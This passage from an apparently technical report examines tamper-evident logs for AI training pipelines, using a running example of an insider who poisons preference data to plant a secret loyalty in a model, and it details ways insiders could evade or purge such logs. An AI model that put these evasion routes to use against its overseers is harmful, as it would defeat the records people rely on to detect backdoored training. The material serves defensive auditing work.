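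An insider may also be able to lengthen the exposure window by blocking the 03:00 head and blaming the network, so the outside party has to treat a missing head as an alarm. The log should publish heads on schedule even when it has no new entries. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a head was blocked or there was nothing to publish. Sample code from Filippo Valsorda, a designer of transparency-log software, publishes a new head about a second after an entry arrives and once a day if there are no new entries. Publishing heads at one-second intervals almost eliminates the exposure window.

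### Split views and witnesses

An operator can also cheat without rewriting anything a reader has seen, by showing different readers different versions of the log. This is called a split view. Here, the log's administrator could send the auditor the true entries, with head 94b7, and send the company's own reviewer a version that blames Engineer 31, with head 41da. If the administrator then only appends entries to each version, every consistency proof that either reader requests against their own old heads will pass. The two readers will discover the fraud only if they compare their heads for the same number of entries.

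A witness, an outside party, makes that comparison for them. It receives each new head with a proof that the log has only grown, checks the proof against the last head it accepted, and countersigns the new head. *tlog witness*, a specification for such services, only requires a witness to remember the latest head of each log. *tlog cosignature* defines a countersignature to mean that, at the stated time, the head was the largest consistent one the witness had seen from that log. An honest witness that has signed 94b7 will refuse to sign 41da, so a reviewer who accepts only countersigned heads will reject the false version.

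One witness may be dishonest or offline, so readers usually require N signatures from a pool of M. N must be large enough that any two groups of N witnesses overlap. Andrew Ayer, writing as agwa on Hacker News, gives the example of a rule that accepts any 3 of 10 witnesses. A malicious operator could have one group of three sign one version and another group sign a different version, with no witness doing anything wrong. Any two groups of N share at least 2N − M members, so with 6 of 10 the operator would need at least two witnesses willing to sign both versions, and with 8 of 10 at least six. Raising N also makes the system less reliable, because an 8-of-10 rule stops working when three witnesses are offline.

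Witnesses do not judge the entries in a log. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, points out that a witness for a firmware log could not tell whether the firmware in it was legitimate. Similarly, a witness would countersign a log containing the 02:10 edit without knowing that the edit existed.

### What a published head gives away

The service sees only hashes, which suits a developer that wants to keep its training process secret. Haber and Stornetta promised "complete privacy" for this reason, but two kinds of information can still leak.

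A log head normally comes with the number of entries, so publishing heads hourly would show competitors how many changes the developer made each hour, including a rush before a product launch. The developer can add dummy entries to hide the pattern or give the heads only to witnesses who agree to keep them private.

The log can also leak entries that are easy to guess. Entry 2 records that Engineer 23 approved Request 2291 at 17:55. In a Merkle tree, the proof that entry 1 is in the log includes the hash of entry 2, so anyone who receives that proof can try to guess the text behind the hash. With 500 possible engineers, 10,000 request numbers, 1,440 minutes in the day and two outcomes, the entry has 14.4 billion possible versions. A computer that tests ten million per second would try them all in 24 minutes. The data edit is harder to guess because its entry contains a hash of secret data,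 but a log will hold many entries like the approval.

The logger can prevent such guessing by adding a salt, a long random value, to each entry before hashing it. With 128 random bits, guessing is infeasible even for somebody who knows every other field. The logger must keep the salt with the entry and give both to authorised reviewers, who need both to recompute the hash. Each entry needs its own salt, because a reviewer who was shown one entry could otherwise use its salt to guess the contents of all the others.

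### Why browsers demand logged certificates

Certificate Transparency is the longest-running large deployment of tamper-evident logs. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that a certain cryptographic key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and any authority that a browser trusts can generally issue one for any site. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the breach as the motivation for Certificate Transparency. The system puts certificates in public logs where site owners can find them, but it does not stop authorities from issuing bad ones.

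Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority sends a draft to public logs run by several organisations. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree, and the authority includes these promises in the certificate. Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without promises from at least two logs. Monitors download all the entries, recompute the trees to check them against the published tree heads, and alert site owners to certificates that contain their domain names.

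Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains why the promise was a compromise. In a simpler design, the authority would wait for the log to include the certificate and then attach a proof. If the log built one tree a day, this would have delayed new certificates by 12 hours on average, which website owners would not have accepted. With the promise, a browser accepts the certificate before it is included, and Chrome gives logs up to 24 hours to include it. But if an authority colluded with two logs, the certificate might never appear in public.

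Training pipelines could avoid this compromise. If witnesses respond within seconds, the storage service could hold back the 02:10 edit until a countersigned head covers its entry. The edit then could not take effect while its entry could still be rewritten, and few engineers would object to the delay.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a service that millions of devices use to look up internet addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for it without permission. Anyone who held one of the matching keys and could intercept traffic could have impersonated the service to users whose software trusted Fina. Fina said it had entered the wrong address during internal tests. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack.

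The certificates were in public logs from the start, but Cloudflare missed all twelve, even though it operates such logs and sells monitoring to its customers. By its own account, it failed in three ways: its system raised no alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filtering could not handle the number of certificates Cloudflare manages, and because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

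Outsiders noticed the certificates instead. A post about them appeared on Hacker News on 1 September 2025, about eighteen months after the first was issued. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its vulnerability programme, and acted only after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described three of the certificates on a public mailing list. By the next evening, other readers of that list had searched the public certificate logs, which anyone can do without permission, and pointed out more suspicious certificates from Fina, including one for an address that belongs to Oracle.

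The discovery also depended partly on luck. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most software for address lookups does not, and Cloudflare admits that it would have learned nothing if Fina had not logged its test certificates.

### A flipped bit and other failures

The logs themselves have failed repeatedly. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. The head that the monitor computed from the first 65,569,149 entries did not match the one DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) recounts that Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. By flipping the bits of that entry's correct hash one at a time, he found that the hash in the tree was wrong by a single bit. The probable cause was faulty hardware or a cosmic ray.

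DigiCert could not repair the log. Correcting the hash would have contradicted tree heads that DigiCert had already signed, and finding an entry that matched the wrong hash would have required breaking SHA-256. Google's monitoring had also found the fault, and *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) announced the log's retirement. Websites kept working because their certificates carried promises from other logs as well.

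A failed check does not prove that anyone cheated. In this case, an accidental error was easy to tell apart from tampering because the hash was wrong by a single bit, while changing a name from Engineer 17 to Engineer 31 would have produced a completely different hash. A developer should still expect false alarms and anchor the same entries in more than one log.

More recent logs have also failed. DigiCert's Yeti 2025 suffered unrecoverable errors, and *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced the log's retirement in July 2025. In September 2025, IPng Networks, a small operator, retired part of a log about two weeks after starting it because a software bug had put wrong data in two places in the tree.

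A hash stored outside a log can reveal damage, but repairing the damage requires an outside copy. *Oak 2022* (2022) reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, discovered corrupted entries in one of its logs in March 2022, identified 370 of them by comparing the log with a mirror run by Google, and retrieved the correct data from the mirror. Neither a hash nor a copy helps with an entry that the logger never wrote. In April 2026, the authority Certainly issued certificates so fast during a capacity test that its internal audit log lost some or all of the expected entries for 5,868 of them. *Missing audit log entries for certificates issued during capacity testing* (djeffery, 2026) reports that the company found the gap during its annual audit. Even if Certainly had anchored that log every minute, the anchored version would already have lacked those entries.

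### How far readers compare what they see

Certificate Transparency's designers expected browsers to "gossip", exchanging the signed tree heads they had received so that they could detect a log showing different versions to different users. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft that has since expired, describes three ways to do this. At the end of 2023, Educated Guesswork reported no known browser implementation. Browsers have no natural way to find each other, and asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting.

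Chrome checks only a sample of the promises its users encounter, to see whether Google has seen the certificates in the logs. Chrome engineers put the sampling rate at one connection in 10,000 in their answers to *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024). Sampling at this rate revealed that a log called Sabre 2025h1 had failed to publish certificates on time. But one of the engineers, Joe DeBlasio, wrote that the method "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack". If an attacker used an unlogged certificate on one victim for 100 connections, Chrome would have about a 1% chance of sampling any of them.

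Monitors compare what they download with published heads, and people like Ayer report mismatches. This checks the whole log but doesn't catch an operator who shows the monitors one version and a chosen victim another. Monitoring can also fail for mundane reasons. When one of Cloudflare's own new logs developed a fault in July 2025, Cloudflare's monitor detected and recorded the problem but alerted nobody. Valenta (2025) acknowledged this in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* after an outsider had reported the problem.

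### Witnesses and software-signing logs in 2025 and 2026

Witnessing should close the split-view gap, but it is still new. An early network consists of 15 small devices held by trusted custodians. All run under one organisation, Google's TrustFabric team, and transparency.dev calls for more independent operators. The team also runs cloud witnesses, but in 2026 transparency.dev listed only development and staging versions, with the production witness still in preparation.

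IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness, both run on a best-effort basis, and a production witness with no launch date. Too few independent organisations promise to keep a witness running. Capacity does not seem to be the obstacle, since IPng has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second. One more log, for training changes, would add little load.

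Logs for software signatures have moved in the same direction. Sigstore is a public service for signing software, and its log, Rekor, records the signatures. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the log is meant to stop anyone from producing a signature and then hiding it. If someone signs software with a developer's stolen identity, the developer can find the signature in the log. Sigstore released a redesigned version, Rekor v2, in October 2025, and Sigstore's *Releases* shows that it enabled witnessing a month later. Rekor v2 starts a new log each year and serves it as fixed files, which are cheap to host and copy. Let's Encrypt has also moved its certificate logs to fixed files.

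An AI developer could use Rekor as an anchor today by signing each log head and submitting the signature. Sigstore's public service has a 99.5% availability target, which permits almost 44 hours of downtime a year, so the developer would need a second anchor to keep its exposure window short. These services are also less independent than their number suggests, because Rekor v2 runs on Tessera, software from the same TrustFabric team that operates many of the witnesses.

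### Why training changes are harder to watch

A site owner knows which certificates it ordered, so it can treat any other certificate in its name as suspect. Outsiders have no such test for training changes, because whether 200 new preference records belong in a dataset depends on plans they have never seen and on content that may look harmless even to an expert. Outsiders also have much less reason to search. A bank loses customers if someone impersonates its website, but a person whom a secretly loyal model might harm cannot know which of the developer's datasets to worry about.

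Ayer found the fault in Yeti 2022 because he had downloaded every entry. Outsiders cannot do this with a training log, because its entries must stay confidential, though they can hold its heads and countersign them. Witnesses would have countersigned every head of Yeti 2022, since the wrong bit entered the log before DigiCert signed the head and every later head was consistent with the one before. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on the log's operator from checks on whether the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often complete some of the checks and believe they have done them all. A developer that publishes witnessed heads could easily lead the public to believe that all the checks have been done.

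The certificate record also consists mostly of mistakes. Educated Guesswork notes that many problems at certificate authorities are simple errors that nobody is trying to hide, and Fina's certificates reached the logs because Fina submitted them. The record is good evidence that open logs expose careless acts, but much weaker evidence that they would expose an engineer who knows about the log and writes an entry to look routine.

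Two parts of the system could still work inside a company. The first is having someone with a personal stake check the changes. Each dataset could have a named maintainer who gets a message about every change, much as a site owner does about new certificates. The maintainer would probably notice an unfamiliar batch. Cloudflare's experience suggests sending few enough messages that people read them.

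The second is refusal. Certificate authorities log their certificates largely because browsers reject unlogged ones. The program that launches training jobs could likewise refuse any job whose data and settings do not match hashes in a witnessed log. This would stop a job that used data edited while an administrator had logging switched off, unless that administrator also controlled the launcher. It would not have stopped job 8812, because the engineer's edits were in the log.

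## Prototypes that log machine-learning pipelines and what they cost

Anchors and witnesses protect entries that have already been written. Researchers have also built prototypes that write the entries for machine-learning pipelines, with added computation that ranges from a few per cent of training time to many hours. Capture, which means getting every relevant event into the log, is a harder problem than this overhead. An insider who can keep an event out of the log doesn't need to tamper with the log afterwards, and some of these prototypes leave the logging to the person whose actions they should record.

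### A logger attached to the training script

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, by three researchers at Brown University, describes a design with three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters turn pipeline events into structured entries. The store layer appends these entries to a hash chain. The use layer lets an auditor verify the chain, select the entries for one model or dataset, and export them for an investigation.

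Every entry has fields for the event number, time, system, actor, event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, the previous and current hashes, and an optional signature. These fields could hold the three night-time entries from the running example, with the sampling weight and file hashes in the details. The researchers also wrote an open-source Python library, llm-audit-trail, that implements part of the design. Their description of the library's entries omits the actor, which is the first thing someone investigating the 02:10 edit would want to know.

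The library logs training through a callback, a function that the training program runs at set moments. The user adds it to a script for Hugging Face's Trainer, a common training tool, by changing a single argument. The callback logs the start and end of fine-tuning, each pass through the data, each evaluation and each saved checkpoint, along with settings such as the learning rate and the random seed. A separate function registers datasets by version, origin, number of rows and, optionally, a content hash. Without the hash, the log would show that the preference dataset had grown from 40,000 rows to 40,200, but not that an insider had swapped 200 records for 200 others.

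People record their decisions with a command-line tool, which writes approvals, waivers and attestations to the same log. They enter the decision's owner, the reason, the models or datasets covered, and any conditions and supporting documents. These fields let a program check whether an approval covered what actually ran. But the user types in the owner's name, and the paper describes no check on the user's identity, so an engineer could enter an approval in a colleague's name.

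The paper states that replaying the library's hash chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Because the chain is unkeyed, replaying it confirms this only if the auditor also has a hash or an entry count from outside the log, but the paper makes external anchoring optional.

The paper calls the overhead "modest" but reports no measurements of time, memory or storage. The overhead is probably small, since a callback like this writes only a few lines per pass through the data.

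A bigger problem is that the engineer controls the training script and can delete the callback argument. Job 8812 would then train exactly as before and leave no entry. The engineer could also keep the callback and register the dataset under its old hash, 9c41. Even an untouched callback would have missed the 02:10 edit, because no training script was running then. The library therefore only records users who cooperate. That may be enough for the cases in the paper, such as a bank that needs to find out which version of its mortgage chatbot gave a customer bad advice, but it is not enough to catch an insider.

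### Four places to capture a change

A developer can capture events in the training script, in the job scheduler that assigns work to the cluster, in the storage layer or in the hardware.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training script | Settings, results, checkpoints | Anything done outside the script | Anyone who can edit the script |
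| Job scheduler | Who started which job, when, and from which job file | Data changed under the same file name; files that the job downloads later | Anyone who can start a job without the scheduler; its administrators |
| Storage layer | Every read and write, with the credential used | Data hidden in the code or fetched from elsewhere | Storage administrators |
| Hardware | Which software started, in a statement signed by the chip | Whether the data were harmless | Anyone who can exploit a flaw in the chip or tamper with it physically |

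The storage layer seems the best place to record data edits, because engineers have to go through it to change the shared dataset. The scheduler is the natural place to record job launches, but Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) warn in *Atlas* that traditional schedulers on scientific computing clusters often lack the detailed monitoring this requires. They also point out that popular experiment-tracking tools, such as Weights & Biases, typically store unauthenticated records, so a reader can't verify who or what produced them.

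No single logging point covers everything, but an insider who evades one may leave traces at another. If the engineer removes the callback, the scheduler still has a record of job 8812 and the storage service still has a record of the edit. This works best when different people administer the two systems, because a single administrator could remove the traces from both.

### Signed records from protected hardware

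Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, moves capture out of the user's hands. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents safe even from the machine's administrator. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running there. For each stage of a pipeline, such as data preparation or training, Atlas works as follows:

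1. A monitoring program hashes the data, configuration and weights that enter the stage.
2. A verification service checks these hashes against a list of known good values and checks the signatures on earlier records.
3. The stage runs inside the protected environment.
4. The monitoring program hashes the output and signs a record of the inputs, the operations and the result, with a key generated inside the environment.
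5. A modified version of Rekor, the software-signing log, stores the record.

Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a finished model back through every stage. In the running example, the signed record for job 8812 would list data e07a and settings b81d. An auditor who expected 9c41 and 52be would notice the difference, and the engineer couldn't forge a record with the expected hashes without the key. Someone other than the engineer has to control the list of known good values. If the engineer could add e07a to it, Atlas would certify the poisoned run as correct.

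Atlas also assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and it excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. It assumes that the log's operator and the people who verify it can be trusted. This is reasonable for the researchers' main concern, dishonest cloud providers and model-sharing sites, but it is a poor assumption for a developer whose own staff run the log. Such a developer would also need outside witnesses.

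Spoczynski and colleagues built their prototype on Intel TDX, which protects CPUs, whereas large models train mostly on GPUs. They secure data transfers between the two, but they describe GPU attestation as a remaining difficulty and leave distributed training to future work.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly for generating the records. The tests involved fine-tuning BERT (a small language model from 2018) and a program that ranks search results, with variants built on models of about two billion parameters. The figure for a frontier model is hard to predict. Writing the records might take a smaller share of a longer run, but protecting thousands of GPUs and the connections between them could add more overhead.

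### An entry for every training example

Atlas treats a dataset as one object with one hash. FG-Trac, presented in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026), logs each example separately. It records when the pipeline loads the example, whether the example belongs to the training or the test set, and when training uses it. FG-Trac combines these entries in a Merkle tree and stores the top hash in a blockchain, a public chain of records that many parties hold.

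With such a log, a reviewer could see that job 8812 used each of the 200 new records about twenty times as often as an old one. This would reveal the higher sampling weight even if the entry for the configuration change were missing.

FG-Trac also estimates how much training on one example affected the model's performance on another. For a training example j and a target example i, the score is

`influence(j on i) = sum over checkpoints c of g_c(i) · g_c(j)`

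Here g_c(i) is the gradient for example i at checkpoint c, a list of numbers that shows how the model's error on i would change if each weight changed slightly. The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. A positive score means training on j also tends to reduce the error on i. In one test with small photographs, a deer picture scored between 8.85 and 12.14 for the other deer pictures it helped most, and about −1.6 for pictures of frogs, cats and horses.

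An investigator with a suspicious answer from a model could use these scores to rank the training records that pushed the model towards it. But the investigator would need the answer first, and a secret loyalty may not appear in any test.

Chen and colleagues measured the cost on a single GPU:

| Task | Time per pass without FG-Trac | Time per pass with FG-Trac | Size of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
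| Sorting 60,000 small photographs into ten classes | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| Detecting autism from 871 people's brain scans | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 1.07 GB |
| Detecting ADHD from 582 people's brain scans | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 0.48 GB |

The image classifier slowed down by less than 2%, while the brain-scan model took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long. The researchers attribute the larger slowdown to logging every batch and storing gradients for the influence scores. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the tests.

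All of these models are tiny compared with a large language model, but the logging should scale well. The photograph log covers 100 passes and uses about 200 bytes per photograph per pass. At that rate, logging one pass through 40,200 preference records would take 8 MB, and one pass through a billion documents would take 200 GB. Influence scores should scale less well, because computing the gradient for a training record takes roughly as much compute as training on it. Scoring a whole dataset at ten checkpoints would therefore take about as much compute as ten more passes through the data.

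FG-Trac has two weaknesses against insiders. Chen and colleagues write that it anchors its log periodically, but their published algorithm does so only after the training loop ends, so log entries can be exposed to tampering for as long as the run lasts. They also acknowledge that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who deliberately bypass or suppress the logging, and suggest protected hardware as a remedy.

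### The first milliseconds after an event

Even a captured entry is vulnerable until it reaches a place where the insider can't alter it. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in operating-system logs. A busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of entries per second, and storing each one separately is too slow, so many systems collect entries for tens of seconds and send them together. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites an attack that can erase its traces within a few hundred milliseconds.

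HardLog sends log entries to a small separate computer connected by USB, which accepts new entries but does not let the main machine change or delete old ones. Before a program starts or permissions change, which are the usual ways for an attacker to gain control, the main machine waits until the device has all the entries so far. Less dangerous and more frequent events, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, and their entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. Programs such as Firefox and several databases ran 6.3% slower on average with HardLog.

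A gap of 15 milliseconds is not always short enough, since later attacks have taken only about 5. A log of pipeline changes can avoid the gap by making the pipeline wait until each entry is written, because even 100,000 entries a day come to just over one per second. In tests by Ahmad and colleagues, writing a 512-byte block over USB took about 90 microseconds, so a 2 kB entry would take less than 0.4 milliseconds. At 100,000 entries a day, the waiting would add up to about 36 seconds.

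A logger under heavy load can also drop entries before it seals them, much as Certainly's internal log did during its capacity test, and replaying the chain will not reveal the loss. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* reports that existing tamper-evident systems suffer severe losses under heavy load, while its own system, Nitro, loses almost nothing. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems under high stress and 2 to 10 times better in realistic conditions. It runs on eBPF, a Linux feature that lets administrators add small, checked programs to the core of the operating system without rebuilding it.

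Near-zero loss is impressive for an operating system's log, but a pipeline log should aim to lose nothing, because the one missing entry could be the 02:10 edit. The simplest way to achieve this is for the storage service to refuse any edit it cannot log.

HardLog is less suited to catching administrators. Ahmad and colleagues assume that the machine is uncompromised at first and that the attacker starts with an ordinary account. The attacker then has to break in, which leaves log entries. They ignore anything logged after the break-in. An administrator already has full control and can switch off logging without breaking in. HardLog would help more against the engineer in the example, who might have to steal administrator rights first.

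The hardware for this kind of protection is cheap. Guardiola Múzquiz et al. built write-once USB storage from a single-board computer for about 100 euros. Software support may be harder to find. In August 2025, Microsoft archived the code that Ahmad and colleagues had published for HardLog, so a developer using it would have to maintain its own version.

### Checking the log against what the job read

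Suppose the engineer launches job 8812 with a false entry that lists data 9c41. The job still has to get the poisoned data from somewhere, and a developer can use this to check the log:

1. The scheduler gives every job its own credential and logs the hashes of the inputs that the job is supposed to use.
2. The storage service logs each file that the job reads with this credential, along with a hash of the data it delivered.
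3. A separate program compares the two lists.

For job 8812, the scheduler's list would contain 9c41 and the storage service's list would contain e07a. The program could stop the job within seconds. It should also flag files that the job was supposed to use but never read, since the job may be getting its data elsewhere.

Hashing training data takes little computation. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) mentions FineWeb, a 44-terabyte collection of web text for pre-training. A processor core that hashes one gigabyte per second would need about 12 hours to hash it, and a hundred such cores would need just over seven minutes. One core would hash a preference dataset of 40,200 records at 2 kB each in less than a tenth of a second.

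The engineer could try to avoid the storage service. Two hundred records of 2 kB total only 400 kB, so they would fit inside the training script. The script could also download them from the internet. To guard against both, the developer would have to hash the code along with the data and settings, and allow training jobs to connect only to approved storage. The job-launch entry in the running example lists only data and settings, so it would need another field for the code.

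This check shows which files a job read, but a job can read a file without using most of it, or use some records far more often than the settings allow. The check also fails if one insider controls both the scheduler and the storage service. To find out which data the weights were trained on, an auditor has to examine the training computation.

### Replaying part of a run

Training is a calculation, so an auditor can repeat it. The auditor takes a checkpoint from the run, trains for a few more steps with the logged data, settings, code and random seed, and compares the result with the weights the developer saved at that step. If the real run used an extra batch of data, the results should differ. This test can also reveal that somebody trained a model elsewhere and copied its weights over the legitimate file, because replaying the training from the previous checkpoint would not produce them.

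An auditor could probably detect an omission by replaying only a few training steps. Suppose training uses batches of 64 records and the log leaves out both the 200 new records and the higher sampling weight. With the weight at 20, about 99.8% of batches contain at least one new record, so replaying almost any step would expose the omission. With the weight at 1, only 27% of batches do, but ten randomly chosen steps would still have a 96% chance of including at least one such batch. These figures assume that an honest replay produces exactly the same model weights as the original run.

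In practice, repeating a training run often doesn't produce exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding gives 1. GPUs split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware and the software's scheduling. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing these differences, gives an example in which the same computation yields 0 on one NVIDIA GPU, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. Over many training steps, such small differences can add up to noticeably different weights.

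An auditor could accept approximate matches, but then a subtle change might pass as rounding error. This is probably less of a problem in short replays, since one unlogged record in a batch of 64 should change a single step by far more than rounding does. After thousands of steps, the rounding errors may have grown large enough to hide such a change. Accepting approximate matches also requires the developer to save the full weights, since hashes cannot show whether two sets of weights are close.

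The alternative is to make the replay exact. *Hawkeye* describes switching off the hardware features that cause the variation. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer instead computes with more digits than necessary and regularly rounds the results, which removes most small differences between GPUs. Values close to a rounding boundary can still round differently. If one GPU gets 0.4999 and another gets 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values so that the auditor can round them the same way.

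Trainers and auditors using this method got identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU when they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from start to finish and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. A Merkle tree over the saved weights lets the two sides compare their runs efficiently and find where the runs first differ. But a model with a trillion parameters is about 8,500 times the size of that GPT-2, and its training is spread over many machines whose communication adds further variation.

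### Proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof would let the auditor skip the replay. It is a short piece of data that lets a verifier check that a calculation followed stated rules, without seeing the private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes such proofs for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

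Before training, the developer publishes hashes that fix the starting model, the dataset and the training rules, including the learning rate and how the program picks records for each batch. For each training step, it generates a proof that the batch came from the fixed dataset and that the new weights follow from the old ones. Finally, it merges the proofs into one. In the "public" mode, the program picks batches using a published random seed, so the verifier can work out which records each batch used.

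This would stop the engineer from adding data or raising the sampling weight after the developer had published the hashes. The proof for job 8812 would fail because the new records were not in the fixed dataset, and it would also fail for weights trained elsewhere. Unlike Atlas, this approach does not require the auditor to trust the developer's hardware. But if the engineer added the 200 records before publication, the developer would have a valid proof of a poisoned run.

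The verifier has very little to do. Checking the final proof took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, and the proof was 4.1 MB in size. The developer bears nearly all the cost:

| Size of the added matrices (LoRA rank) | Proving time per step | Peak memory | Proving time for 10,000 steps, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.8 s | 23.6 GB | 47 hours |
| 16 | 31.2 s | 37.9 GB | 87 hours |

These times are for texts of 2,048 tokens (word pieces) on a server with two to four large GPUs. Doubling the length to 4,096 tokens raised the time per step to 40 seconds at rank 8. The proofs also require simplified arithmetic, which made the models about 2 to 3% worse at predicting text, by a standard measure.

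These results warrant caution. The fine-tuning configuration lists the matrix sizes, batch size and optimiser but not the base model, so readers can't tell how the overhead relates to model size. The step counts also look inconsistent. One pass through the main dataset of 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes about 3,100 steps, but Akgül and colleagues give figures for passes of 10,000 steps. They also write that fine-tuning all of a model's weights still takes a lot of computation to prove, so a developer that updates all the weights in post-training could not use the method yet.

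### Seventy-three gigabytes or two exabytes

A log of changes is small. At 100,000 entries a day and 2 kB per entry, it grows by 200 MB a day, or 73 GB a year. Ten years of entries would fit on one ordinary disk, so a developer has no need to delete them early to save on storage costs.

Saving a large model's weights takes a lot of storage. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters according to Hohensinner and colleagues. At 2 bytes per parameter, each snapshot of its weights would take up 2 terabytes. The table compares ways to record a million-step training run for a model of this size.

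| What the developer keeps | Storage |
|---|---|
| A 32-byte hash of the weights after every step | 32 MB |
| One year of log entries | 73 GB |
| The weights after every thousandth step | 2 petabytes |
| The weights after every step | 2 exabytes |

Two exabytes is about 27 million times the size of the yearly log. A developer that wants to replay steps would need even more storage, because the weights alone are not enough to resume training. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each parameter. At 4 bytes per average, storing them would increase each snapshot from 2 to 10 terabytes and the total to 10 exabytes.

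Datasets need much less space, because the developer can store each version as a list of changes. The 02:10 edit would add only the 200 new records, which take up less than a megabyte. The hashes would show whether a reconstructed version is correct.

To log the weights, a developer could combine two rows of the table by keeping a hash of every step and a full snapshot every thousand steps. An auditor could then pick any step at random, start from the nearest earlier snapshot and replay at most a thousand steps, or 0.1% of the run. But the hash only matches if the replay is exact, and researchers have managed exact replay across different GPUs only for models thousands of times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. Until that changes, auditors of a model that large will have to compare full snapshots and accept some rounding error, or rely on the records of what went into the run.

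## Who can read or purge a log, and how long it is kept

Auditors who can't replay a training run depend on the record of what went into it, and the safety of that record depends on the permissions around it. Someone at the developer can usually turn off logging or empty the storage that holds the log. Judging by the manuals of two large cloud providers, a standard set-up leaves an insider several ways to change a pipeline and then remove the log entries, but removing the evidence that someone interfered with the logging is much harder.

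### Five powers over a log

A person may be able to write entries, read them, change what the log captures, change how long it keeps entries, or delete them. The table shows who usually holds each power when a developer trains on rented cloud machines.

| Power | Usual holder | What the holder could do if they can also change the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Writing entries | The cloud provider's logging service, or the developer's own programs for events inside the pipeline | Add false entries or leave out true ones |
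| Reading entries | Security staff and administrators | Learn which actions leave entries and whether anyone is investigating |
| Changing what the log captures | Account administrators | Switch off data logging, make the edit and switch it back on |
| Changing retention | Storage administrators | Shorten the period and let the system purge the entries |
| Deleting entries | Storage administrators | Remove the entries directly |

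Someone with access to the pipeline and any one of the last three powers can make a change and get rid of its entry. Control of the developer's own logging program is just as dangerous, because whoever has it can prevent the entry from being written. Read access doesn't let an insider erase entries, but it helps them choose how to hide a change.

One person often holds several of these powers. Amazon Web Services customers usually keep both datasets and logs in S3, Amazon's file storage service, so the same administrator may manage both the training data and the logs. Executives may have no permissions themselves, but they can give orders to the people who do, and Banerjee and Aarne note that executives may also influence internal reviews.

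The obvious remedy is to keep the last three powers away from everyone who works on the pipeline. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, offers a way to do this. It copies events to a storage area (a "bucket") according to a setting called a trail, and a company's central account can create one trail for the whole organisation. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* explains that team accounts can see such a trail but can't change or delete it, and by default can't open its log files. An engineer in a team account would then hold none of the three powers over that log, though the central account's administrator would probably still hold all of them.

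### What a new cloud account records

AWS gives every customer a searchable history of the past 90 days of management events, such as creating a machine or changing a permission. The customer's own trail settings don't affect this history. It excludes data events, such as writing to a stored file, which the customer must set up a trail to record.

According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Admin Activity logs record changes to the configuration of a customer's resources, and the customer can't switch these logs off. Data Access logs record changes to the stored data and are off by default for every service except BigQuery, a database, because they can be very large.

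Suppose the engineer in the running example made the three changes in a new account on either service, with the preference dataset and the settings file in ordinary cloud storage. The provider would log the 02:19 launch if job 8812 started a new machine, but it would not log the 200 records or the higher sampling weight. If the developer's own scheduler sent the job to machines that were already running, the provider would probably log none of the three changes.

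A developer should therefore switch on data logging first. CloudTrail lets customers limit the volume by selecting which data events to log. For example, a developer could record every write to a training dataset without recording the millions of reads during training.

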